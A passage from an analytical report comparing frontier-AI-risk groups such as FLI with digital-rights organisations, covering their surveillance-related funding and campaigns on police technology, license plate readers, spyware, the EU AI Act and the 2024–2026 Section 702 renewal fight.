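FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $8.4 million on grantmaking and $5.3 million on policy research and advocacy. It raised only about $85,000 that year and took the rest from its endowment, which comes from a large 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

In February 2026 FLI launched an $8 million advertising campaign in the United States. That is more than it spent on all its policy work in 2024. By the estimate above, it is also 30% to 83% of what the ACLU, EFF and the Fight for the Future Education Fund together spend on surveillance in a year. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, describes two of the advertisements, neither of which concerns surveillance. One is about whether children will still have human friends and teachers and be able to think for themselves, and the other praises the hands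 that built America. FLI could clearly pay for a larger publicity campaign on Section 702 than Fight for the Future's charity could afford, but it chose other subjects for its biggest advertising purchase.

Work on AI-enabled power concentration, the frontier-risk cause closest to surveillance, has much less money. The $4 million grant program that 80,000 Hours counted may be the same as FLI's program of up to $5 million, so adding them could count the same money twice.

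If $4 million were all the money in that field, surveillance work at the three established groups would have 2.4 to 6.6 times as much funding. With logarithmic returns and everything else equal, an extra dollar would do that many times as much good in the smaller field. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, this is a gap of 0.8 to 1.6 points, well within what it considers a close call. The comparison is also uneven because it sets a grant program, which may pay out over several years, against the annual spending of three organizations. Both figures leave out other groups. The difference in funding is therefore a weak reason to prefer either cause, and a funder would do better to compare particular projects.

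### What $1 million would buy

A gift of $1 million would barely register in the ACLU's budget and would transform Fight for the Future's charity.

| Recipient | $1 million as a share of yearly spending | As a share of estimated surveillance spending |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU (national) | 0.2% | 6% to 21% |
| EFF | 3.9% | 11% to 22% |
| Fight for the Future Education Fund | 59% | 160% to 320% |
| FLI | 5.7% | not applicable |
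| Power-concentration grant program | 25% of the $4 million | not applicable |

The last column assumes that the whole gift goes to surveillance. If a donor gave the ACLU $1 million without restrictions and the ACLU spent it in its usual proportions, surveillance work would gain between $10,000 and $35,000. It might gain less, because the ACLU doesn't spread new money evenly. Its national spending rose by $98.2 million in the year to March 2025, and $81.4 million of the increase went to affiliate support. Spending on legal work rose by only $1.8 million.

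Restricting the gift to surveillance only partly ensures that it adds to surveillance spending. Suppose the ACLU had planned to spend $10 million of its own money on surveillance. After receiving a restricted gift of $1 million, it could spend $9 million of its own and move the other $1 million to immigration cases. The donor would get an accurate report that the gift was spent on surveillance, but the surveillance budget would still be $10 million. The smaller groups could do the same with their unrestricted money. At the Fight for the Future Education Fund, donors restricted only $155,000 of the $2.3 million they gave. To avoid this, a donor would need to fund work that the organization would not otherwise have done, and ask for evidence of its earlier plans.

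EFF spent about $169,000 per employee on pay and benefits, so $1 million would pay for five or six people for a year, or one person for nearly six years. The case that produced the ruling on backdoor searches took more than a decade. A frontier-risk funder that wants to support litigation would need to commit for longer than the usual one- or two-year grant, or pay for part of a case that an established group intends to pursue to the end.

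### Which work is short of money

The ACLU as a whole is not short of money. In the year to March 2025, its revenue exceeded its spending by $72.8 million before investment gains, and it had net assets of $974.6 million at year-end. It was also hiring 105 new staff. If its surveillance lawyers lack resources, that is mainly because the ACLU's leaders consider deportations, voting or abortion more urgent, which is reasonable in the current political situation. An outside funder with different priorities could still help by paying for work to which the ACLU gives low priority.

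Surveillance litigation may be one such case. In the year to March 2024, the two relevant projects received $2.4 million in free legal work, about a seventh of what the voting project received. A $1 million grant would equal 41% of that $2.4 million. This is only suggestive, because the projects may have needed little outside help. Money also can't supply the proof of spying that a plaintiff needs.

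Fight for the Future's charity depends heavily on two donors, who supplied 79% of its contributions in the year to June 2025. It ended that year with enough money to cover more than a year of spending, but if either donor left, it might have to cut staff fairly soon. The ACLU Foundation also has large donors, one of whom gave nearly $20 million in the year to March 2024. That was almost as much as EFF's entire revenue, but it was only about 12% of the foundation's contributions, and the foundation could keep working without it.

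None of these accounts has a separate line for technical research, so it is impossible to tell from them whether tests of what AI systems can do with personal data lack funding. Such testing is the work for which frontier-risk groups have the best claim to special expertise.

Outside the United States, the sums are much smaller. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes grants for legal action totaling just over €800,000, or about €34,000 each for 24 digital-rights projects in more than ten countries. One gift of $1 million could roughly double the number of projects. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, plans to spend about €2.7 million in 2026, so the same gift would cover around a third of its budget. Its *Supporters & finances* also shows that it covered a 2025 deficit from its reserves and expects foundations to supply more than half of the money it needs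 in 2026.

For donors who care about surveillance worldwide, a dollar probably achieves more at these groups than at the ACLU, though it would do little to advance a warrant rule in Congress. Cuts to foreign aid could widen this difference. The ACLU takes no government money, according to its *Financial Info* page, so it would not lose any grants directly. Groups in poorer countries are more exposed because they have few local foundations to turn to. The budgets of two European organizations don't show how much those groups have lost.

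### Grants between the two sides, and displacement

FLI's grants in 2024 went mainly to research and to groups that work on AI risk. Its annual report highlights six grants totaling $4.2 million. The largest were $1.85 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. None of the six went to a digital-rights organization. The six make up only about half of FLI's grantmaking that year, so they don't rule out a smaller grant to one.

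FLI gave $250,000 to Encode, one of the newcomers to the surveillance campaigns. That was about 3% of what FLI spent on grantmaking. Open Philanthropy gave a larger grant, $3 million, to ARI, which has since campaigned to close the data broker loophole. This is the clearest case of frontier-risk money helping to pay for surveillance advocacy. But both grants were for general support, so the recipients could spend the money on any part of their agendas. ARI's grant doesn't show how much its surveillance work cost, or whether ARI would have done it anyway with money from someone else.

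FLI can't have taken much donor money from the digital-rights groups in 2024, since it raised only $85,000 that year. The money it spent on Encode came from its existing endowment and would otherwise have gone to another FLI project or stayed invested, so any loss would have been to other frontier-risk work. However, newcomers that raise money every year may well approach the same donors as EFF.

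EFF's falling revenue is poor evidence that donors are leaving civil liberties for AI risk. Most of the decline came from sources other than donors. If donors were making that shift, the ACLU's grants and contributions should have fallen too, but they rose 64% over nearly the same period, from $268.5 million to $439.0 million. A likely explanation for that increase is the election of Donald Trump in November 2024, in the middle of the ACLU's financial year. Some donors may have moved from EFF to the ACLU for the same reason, but that would be a shift between two digital-rights organizations.

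The Fight for the Future Education Fund would be a better place to look for displacement, because so few donors are involved. Its two largest supporters gave about $1.8 million in the year to June 2025, an average of $0.9 million each. If a frontier-risk funder gave $1 million and one of those two then left, the charity would have little more money than before. Any effect of the new grant would then depend on what the departing donor did next. The audit does not name the two donors. An outsider could see from later accounts that a large gift had stopped, but would have to ask the donor why.

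## Campaigns run without frontier-risk groups

Digital-rights organizations had campaigned against surveillance for decades before any frontier-risk group signed the March letter. Their record provides a baseline for judging what frontier-risk groups add. A new funder might have rescued a campaign that failed because nobody could pay for another lawyer, but might have made no difference to one that failed because most of a city council sided with the police.

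Frontier-risk groups took some part in these fights. Encode's students lobbied for the police surveillance bill in Cary, and the Alliance's 2026 op-ed discussed license plate cameras. FLI lobbied on the EU's AI Act, but on a different part from the digital-rights groups. However, they led none of the surveillance campaigns described here, and they could not have started the oldest. When the ACLU launched its model ordinance in 2016, FLI was two years old and Encode, ARI and the Alliance did not exist.

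### Local limits on police technology

The ACLU's model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), requires a public hearing and city council approval before police acquire a surveillance tool, but does not itself ban any tools. The campaign began in 11 cities with 17 national partners, according to Sparrow Media's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. The partners included the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power, so the campaign had allies on the left and the right from the start.

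Residents who want such a law don't have to write it themselves, because ACLU of Northern California's *How You Can Protect Your Rights in the Age of AI* offers them a toolkit, sample letters and a network of local chapters. They still need a sponsor on the council and enough people at the hearings.

The model spread quickly and then slowed down. In 2021 the ACLU's Chad Marlow celebrated the 20th and 21st laws, in Dayton and Detroit, and put the pace at one new law every 2.67 months. By early 2026 the count was only 26, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, or about one new law every 11 months. The last five laws together added fewer than a million people, since Marlow counted more than 17 million residents under these laws and the ACLU of Georgia now counts nearly 18 million.

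The model law and its drafters were available throughout, so a lack of expertise can't explain the slowdown. The most willing cities probably acted first. Local organizers may also have been scarce, and a newcomer could provide them, as Encode's students did in Cary.

Bans on police face recognition followed a similar course. San Francisco passed the first in 2019. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or in 2023 up to when the article was written. By then, some places had reversed their bans.

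Virginia's reversal was the quickest. The state prohibited local police from using face recognition after officers in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used Clearview AI's software without telling city leaders, then dropped the prohibition a year later. In New Orleans, the council voted 4–2 in 2022 to let officers use face recognition for certain serious crimes with a superior's approval, according to CPO Magazine. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes the retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by the software's developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two.

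Some limits survived these reversals. Virginia still bars police from using face recognition to identify or track people in real time, as do Maryland, Montana and Vermont, according to Security Management's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. This narrower rule has lasted better than the ban. But police may not follow a law even while it remains in force. *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* (Mills, 2025) describes a department that often bypassed the city's limits. Emails and public records helped expose this, and more funding for such checks would probably have exposed it sooner. That funding would have done less to lower the murder rate, which is what persuaded the council.

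### License plate readers

Automated license plate readers photograph passing cars and record each car's plate, location and time. Police can later search these records and often those from other cities. Most of the recent fights over the readers concern one vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta.

In July 2026 the ACLU counted more than 55 localities that had ended Flock contracts in the past year (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). Another 90 did so in August, four times as many as in July, according to figures TechSpot took from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance nonprofit in Oakland. By early December more than 280 police agencies had canceled or declined to renew their Flock contracts, according to Focal News' *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026).

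These totals overstate how many places have given up plate readers for good. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as terminations. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew their contract, mainly because of a dispute over who owns the data, but were still negotiating with Flock weeks later. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) notes that some cities, such as Dunwoody in Georgia, have looked at the same controversy and kept their cameras. Flock claimed about 5,000 police customers in 2025, so roughly 19 in 20 have stayed.

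Even so, the wave is far larger than anything the model ordinance or the face recognition bans achieved, and digital-rights organizations can take only part of the credit. They had warned about plate readers for more than a decade. Several outside events then made many more people listen:

- Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects the early cancellations to President Trump's immigration crackdown.
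- A Super Bowl advertisement for Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, showed cameras finding lost dogs. Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement, but Ring cut ties with Flock in the reaction to it and several cities followed, as Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, reported.
- Police misused the system. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over Flock data.

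Republican governors then joined the opposition. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Greg Abbott of Texas blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and that Florida barred all plate readers from state highways after Ron DeSantis attacked them. The article mentions Secure Justice, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Texas Civil Rights Project and DeFlock, a privacy group that tracks the cameras and the protests against them. It names no frontier-risk group. By September, candidates for governor supported a ban in Pennsylvania and limits in Wisconsin, according to PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026).

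In November, voters in League City, a Houston suburb with 55 Flock cameras, rejected them by 25,436 to 21,673, or 54% to 46%. The vote was advisory, but the council had already resolved to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no" result, according to *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). Voters in York, Maine, also rejected the cameras, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026). In December, Flock cut 391 jobs, 28% of its staff. *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company blamed slower-than-expected growth and did not mention police misuse as a reason.

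This campaign won many supporters, including conservatives, without help from frontier-risk groups. An organization that joined in September 2026 could easily have claimed some credit for dozens of cancellations that were already under way.

The lawsuits have gone much worse. In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose on behalf of two nonprofits, one serving immigrants and one serving Muslims. They argued that the California Constitution requires police to get a warrant before searching records from the city's roughly 500 cameras. A judge dismissed the case in October 2026, following a state appeals court's ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). EFF plans to appeal. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*,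 Nishar and Crocker (2026) argue that the judge ignored Supreme Court decisions about how much a collection of location records reveals.

The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lost a similar case against Norfolk, Virginia, in January 2026. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026) announces that result on behalf of the winning side. In November the Institute for Justice (2026) asked a federal appeals court to hold that tracking people with plate readers is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

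Both cases failed because the judges followed a legal doctrine that predates these camera networks, not because the plaintiffs lacked good lawyers. To change that doctrine, the plaintiffs need higher courts and several more years. Money would help them last that long, and technical evidence might help too. In San Jose, the city compared its network to ordinary surveillance cameras, while an EFF lawyer compared it to tracking someone's cell phone (KTVU, *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*). Researchers can measure how much of a person's life an AI system can reconstruct from plate records, and this is the clearest opening for AI specialists in any of the local campaigns.

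### Ban the Scan

Amnesty International began its Ban the Scan campaign in New York City in January 2021 to get the city to stop the police from using face recognition. The campaign combined volunteer research, publicity and a lawsuit to obtain records.

The research started with a map of the city's cameras, which thousands of volunteers made by marking every camera they could see in street-level photographs of intersections. By early 2022 they had found about 25,500. Amnesty compared the map with police data and census figures and found that neighborhoods with more stop-and-frisk searches also had more cameras that the police could use for face recognition. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a larger share of nonwhite residents had more cameras as well. The map shows where face recognition is possible, but not how often the police ran a search on the footage or whom they were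 looking for.

Amnesty needed the police department's records for that. In August 2020 dozens of officers had surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organizer, and the department confirmed using face recognition in his case. The next month Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York legal group, requested records on the department's use of face recognition at that year's protests. The police refused, so the two groups sued in 2021. In the summer of 2022 a state judge ordered the department to hand over about 2,700 documents.

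This was a win, but it came almost two years after the request and concerned disclosure rather than use. By 2025, neither the map nor the ruling had led to a ban. Eric Adams, a former police captain who became mayor in January 2022, wanted the police to use face recognition more. Crime was also a major political issue in the city, as it was in New Orleans.

A frontier-risk group would probably have changed little. Amnesty already had more volunteers than most campaigns can find, and S.T.O.P. had lawyers who knew New York's records law. A bigger legal budget could have paid for more records requests at the same time, which matters when each takes years. But the campaign lacked a council majority willing to overrule the mayor and the police, and in 2021 frontier-risk groups had no influence in New York politics.

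### Spyware investigations

Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and copies its messages, photographs and calls. The makers sell it to governments and keep their customers secret, and a victim usually notices nothing. Amnesty's Security Lab and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, have done most of the public work of detecting such spyware.

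An investigation starts when someone who suspects an attack on their phone gives investigators a backup or logs from it. The investigators search this data for programs that are not part of the phone's operating system and for connections to web addresses that the spyware uses. If the phones of unrelated people in different countries contain the same traces, the attacks probably came from the same product. To work out which government was responsible, investigators look at who the victims were and scan the internet for the servers that control the spyware. The evidence for which government was responsible is often circumstantial.

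In July 2021 a group of news organizations published the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. The Security Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found that 23 had been infected and another 14 showed signs of attempted infection. It published its method and released its software for free so that others could check the results. Citizen Lab independently reviewed the method.

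Four months later the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling it technology without a license. The department's stated reason was that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. It did not credit the two labs, but they very likely contributed to the decision, because outsiders knew about most of those victims from investigators' examinations of their phones.

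The connection is easier to follow in the lawsuits. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used its service to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. Citizen Lab helped identify more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. WhatsApp sued NSO that October, and in 2025 a jury awarded it about $168 million. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. WhatsApp also had its own server records and the money of its parent company, Meta, so the labs' evidence was only part of the case.

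Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news site, depended much more on forensic evidence. Citizen Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now found Pegasus on the phones of 22 people who worked there, and several of them sued NSO in California in 2022. Without those findings they would have had no proof of an attack, a problem plaintiffs also face in American surveillance cases. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, ruling that it belonged in another country, but an appeals court revived it in 2025.

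Governments have been inconsistent about penalties. In March 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on people and companies behind Predator, a rival product that the Security Lab had investigated the year before. In December 2025 it removed three people from the sanctions list. By then, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had revived a $2 million contract with another spyware maker, Paragon. The US government was now a customer of the industry and less willing to act on the forensic evidence, although that evidence had not weakened.

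Frontier-risk groups had no visible part in this work, and their researchers would need retraining to do it, because testing an AI model is very different from examining a phone. Funding would help more than their researchers would, since the two labs can check only a small fraction of the phones that governments might have attacked, and a few more investigators would find more victims. It is doubtful that finding more victims would lead to more sanctions while the US government is buying spyware.

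### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a natural experiment in specialization, because digital-rights organizations and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied on it at the same time but about different issues.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the Act, which would have restricted police use of live face recognition in public places, with broad exceptions. That November, 115 organizations asked for much more. Statewatch's *EU* gives their statement in full and names its ten drafters, including Access Now, Bits of Freedom and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. None of the ten is a frontier-risk group. Amnesty International signed the statement. Its *Civil society calls on the EU to draw limits on surveillance technology* covers a separate appeal it also backed, about policing, border control and national security.

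The coalition won something on most of its main demands and nearly always had to accept an exemption for the police.

| What the 2021 statement asked for | What the Act contained when adopted in 2024 | What remained allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on remote biometric identification in public, live or from recordings, by anyone | A ban on live use by police | Live searches for certain victims, serious threats and suspects in listed crimes; searches of recordings, under conditions |
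| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education | Use by police and border agencies |
| A ban on predicting who will commit crimes | A ban where the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits | Predictions that also use other evidence |
| A ban on social scoring by companies as well as governments | A ban covering both | Evaluations that don't meet the Act's definition |
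| A public register of high-risk systems in use | A register of those that public authorities use | Police, border and asylum systems, which go in a nonpublic part |

The Act also leaves out systems that governments use exclusively for national security, which may be the largest gap of all.

The coalition nearly won a complete ban on live biometric identification in public, which the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. National governments, which also had to agree, insisted on exceptions, and Parliament's negotiators gave way that December. Statewatch had reported as early as 2021 that interior ministries wanted to let private companies run such systems for the police. The coalition had the expertise to draft detailed amendments and enough support to win a vote in Parliament, but it couldn't persuade the ministries that wanted to use the technology.

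FLI worked on general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The Commission's proposal classified AI by its intended use, so it largely left out models with no particular use. From 2021 onward, FLI argued that the companies building such models should have duties of their own. The final Act requires these companies to provide documentation. Those building the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Most open-source models below that level are exempt from much of the documentation.

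FLI also faced opposition from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. FLI's side mostly won, but that does not prove FLI was the better lobbyist. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and made it much harder for politicians to leave general-purpose models out of the law. FLI was also asking governments to restrict a few companies, most of them American, whereas EDRi was asking them to restrict their own police.

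There is little sign that either side helped the other. The rules on models include harm to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must consider. This gives digital-rights groups a limited basis for raising their concerns, but the rules do not limit police use of face recognition. The two efforts may even have competed. Negotiators settled both subjects in the same few days of December 2023, and members of Parliament who were holding out for rules on models may have been less able to hold out on biometrics as well. This is a guess about private bargaining, and the opposite is also possible, since standing firm on one subject may have made Parliament seem more credible on the other.

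Specializing let each side work on what it knew best, and it gave the issue of general-purpose models an early advocate that it might otherwise have lacked. The biometric campaign probably lost little by not having FLI. FLI had no special knowledge of policing, and one more name on a statement with 115 would have put little extra pressure on interior ministers.

FLI might have helped build public support. EDRi and its allies also ran Reclaim Your Face, an official petition for a law against biometric mass surveillance. Such a petition needs a million signatures before the Commission has to respond, and this one collected fewer than 100,000. Advertising funded by FLI could have raised that number, though a tenfold increase is a lot to expect. Even FLI's open letter on pausing AI, which made news around the world and didn't require proof of EU citizenship, got far fewer than a million signatures.

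## Case history: the Section 702 fight of 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for backdoor searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which tightened the FBI's internal rules for these searches but did not require a judge's approval.

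FLI, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI joined the next round of the Section 702 fight by signing the March 2026 letter. The Intercept (2026) called the new debate a rerun of the earlier one, with higher stakes because of Trump's reelection and the war on Iran. Comparing the two debates can show which demands, arguments and votes were new in 2026.

### From the failed bills of April to the lapse in June

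Supporters of a warrant rule lost an important ally before the first vote. Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) reports that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said in December 2025 that it was important to get the warrant requirement. By April he was urging the House to renew the law without one. He argued that RISAA had worked, saying that an audit had found 278,000 FBI searches for Americans in 2021 that broke the rules, compared with 127 of about 9,000 in the year after RISAA passed.

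Speaker Mike Johnson could lose only two Republicans if every Democrat was present and voted against him. In the early hours of April 17, a five-year renewal with small reforms failed 200–220, with 12 Republicans against it. An 18-month renewal without reforms then failed 197–228, with 20 Republicans against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*. The House passed a ten-day extension instead.

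On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235–191. The bill would have required an FBI lawyer to approve every search for an American and a civil liberties officer outside the FBI to review the searches each month. Deliberate misuse could have led to five years in prison. Supporters said the bill also contained a warrant requirement. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, objected that this part only restated current law, because agencies already needed a court order to target an American for surveillance.

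The three-year bill had no chance in the Senate because House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On April 30 Congress instead extended Section 702 by 45 days, with a House vote of 261–111. In return, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a longtime critic of the program, secured an agreement with Senate Intelligence Committee leaders to have a secret FISA Court opinion declassified within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

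In early June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. On June 5, the Senate voted 47–52 against starting debate on another three-year renewal. On June 11, the House rejected an extension to July 2 by 198–218, and the law expired the next day. The campaigners had stopped a renewal but had not won a warrant rule, and the court's March certification allows collection to continue until March 17, 2027.

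### What the frontier-risk groups did

The three frontier-risk groups were among the 133 signers of the March 19 letter. The signers urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 without first closing the data broker loophole, but they did not specifically ask that backdoor searches require a warrant. Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) gives the letter's full text.

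Demand Progress's press release named eight of the 133 signers, including FLI and much larger organizations such as MoveOn and the teachers' union AFT. The organizers evidently thought FLI's name would help with publicity. But they could have advertised the support of AI groups without FLI, since the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy also signed.

The three groups may also have spent weeks meeting with congressional offices, which a list of signers would not show. Federal lobbying reports can show whether a group lobbied on a bill, but they give its total spending for the quarter, not its spending on each bill. The best evidence would come from congressional staff who could say which groups they met and whether a meeting changed anything.

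On June 18, ARI also issued its own coalition letters to the leaders of the relevant House and Senate committees. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published the House version, whose 14 signers asked for a warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole. Ten of the 14 had signed the March letter, if Restore The Fourth and its political arm count as one group. The other four were ARI, the National Action Network, TechEquity Action and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Organizing a letter takes more effort than signing one, but ARI mostly brought together groups that were already asking Congress for the same things. Its letters also came six days after the law expired, so they can't have helped cause the lapse.

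Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also backed the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which would renew Section 702 with both of these reforms. ARI said the bill had the most comprehensive privacy reforms of any renewal bill. It already had Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers, including Wyden and Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat from California. ARI's endorsement may have helped publicize the bill, but ARI did not have to create the proposal or find its first supporters.

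### Old demands and a newer argument

The newcomers did not add a demand. Digital-rights groups had asked for the same reforms in earlier years, and Congress had voted on both.

The March letter includes a history of the data broker proposal. The House once approved it without objection as an amendment to a defense bill, and the House Judiciary Committee later included it in a bill to renew Section 702. In 2024 the House passed it again as a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, and the Senate voted on it as an amendment to RISAA. It did not become federal law, although Montana unanimously adopted a version for its state agencies in 2025. So a majority of the House had supported the March letter's only specific demand two years before FLI, Encode and the Alliance endorsed it.

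The warrant proposal has had support from both parties for over a decade and has passed the House twice, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. During the previous renewal fight, Sean Vitka of Demand Progress attacked Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, over a renewal bill that Vitka considered a dangerous expansion of warrantless surveillance (The Intercept, 2023). Vitka was still criticizing Himes over Section 702 in March 2026.

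The requests in the 2026 letters overlap heavily:

| Who asked, and when | Court order for backdoor searches | End to the data broker loophole | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 groups, including FLI, Encode and the Alliance, March 19 | No | Yes | None |
| EPIC and more than 90 groups, June 11 | Yes | Yes | Change which companies must assist the agencies; give outside lawyers a stronger role in the FISA Court |
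| ARI and 13 other groups, June 18 | Yes | Yes | None |
| EFF and more than 25 groups, November 12 | Yes | Yes | Keep renewal out of the defense bill |

The two additional reforms in the June 11 row come from the digital-rights organization EPIC (2026). Proposing them requires detailed knowledge of the statute and how the FISA Court works, which EPIC has built up over years. ARI's letter covered only the two best-known reforms.

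The argument about AI was newer than the demands. In the March letter, the signers warned that agencies could feed purchased location and browsing data into AI systems to monitor Americans on an unprecedented scale. They pointed to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow this use of their products. Established groups were also making this argument themselves, so it can't be credited to frontier-risk groups alone, even though AI is their subject. In March, Common Dreams quoted Vitka warning that agencies intended to "supercharge surveillance" with AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter on FISA to Congressional Leadership* made a similar argument about immigrants and racial minorities. Its 20 signers include the ACLU and EPIC but not ARI or any frontier-risk group.

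ARI's letter did cite a technical experiment, which the March letter and the civil rights letter did not. Simon Lermen and colleagues had tested the use of language models to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, and ARI cited their work to support the claim that AI can do in seconds what would take a human investigator hours. This was a small but real addition, because members of Congress have heard many general warnings about AI and a measured result is harder to dismiss. But the experiment was public, so CDT or the Brennan Center could have cited it without ARI's help.

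The AI argument is also a strong reason to close the data broker loophole but a weaker one to restrict backdoor searches. During the April debate, Himes told the House that Section 702 data includes nothing bought from companies and that the program does not use AI to analyze what it collects. If he was right, the danger of combining AI with bulk purchases has little bearing on backdoor searches. The March signers tied closing the loophole to the renewal of Section 702 because Congress had a strong reason to pass that bill.

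### Why the June extension failed

Most of the change in votes between April and June came from Democrats. On April 29, 42 Democrats voted for the three-year bill and 22 Republicans voted against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). On June 11, only 7 Democrats voted for the extension, while 19 Republicans opposed it.

The difference between the bills makes the change more striking. The June bill would have extended Section 702 by only three weeks to allow more negotiation, and Democrats had accepted a similar short extension in April. The House had about 218 Republicans, so at least about 40 Democrats must have voted for the 45-day extension even if every Republican supported it.

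Pulte's appointment is the obvious explanation. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* reported that Republicans had been close to assembling a bipartisan coalition for a longer renewal before Trump picked him. The day before the vote, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said there was nothing to discuss until Trump dropped Pulte. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the appointment had hardened opposition even among Democrats who strongly supported Section 702.

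Their objection was partly about surveillance. Democratic leaders accused Pulte of being willing to search government databases for damaging information about Trump's opponents. Himes compared giving him access to Section 702 data to putting a machine gun in the hands of a five-year-old. Digital-rights groups had long warned that a president could put such a person in charge, which may have made the danger easier for Democrats to see. But advocacy groups can't take credit for the appointment, which was Trump's decision.

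Lobbying in the last few days is a much weaker explanation. The letter from EPIC and more than 90 other groups asked the 42 Democrats who had voted yes in April to reconsider, but it went out on June 11, the day of the House vote, after Jeffries had announced his position. Democratic leaders also called for significant privacy reforms that day. However, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by November, after Pulte's brief time in the job, Himes and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia were again pressing for a quick renewal. That would be surprising if they had opposed the June extension because of a new view of privacy or AI.

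Republican privacy advocates deserve more credit for the lapse than the June vote suggests. If they had not blocked the bills on April 17, Congress might well have renewed the law for 18 months or five years before Trump chose Pulte. They raised the long-standing objection to searches without a warrant. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Thomas Massie of Kentucky telling party leaders to add a warrant requirement if they wanted Republican votes. But not every Republican who voted no in June did so for privacy. Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* reported that several of them wanted the Senate to pass the three-year deal instead.

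Senate Democrats opposed the renewal in protest at Pulte, while seven Republicans objected to the lack of reforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). Had those seven voted with their party, the result would have been 54–45 in favor of starting debate.

So the lapse probably depended on three events: the Republican revolt of April 17, the digital currency ban that sank the three-year bill, and Pulte's appointment. If any one of them had not happened, Section 702 would quite likely have been in force all summer. The reporting does not connect any frontier-risk group with these events.

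### Did AI change anyone's vote?

AI hardly came up in the House debate of April 29, which suggests that the AI argument had not become important to members of Congress. In the copy of the debate on congress.wiki (2026), which is missing some lines, only two of the 13 speakers mention AI. Himes denied that it was relevant to Section 702. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, brought up a demand that AI never be used for mass surveillance of Americans. She had been a committed reformer for years, so AI gave her another argument for reform.

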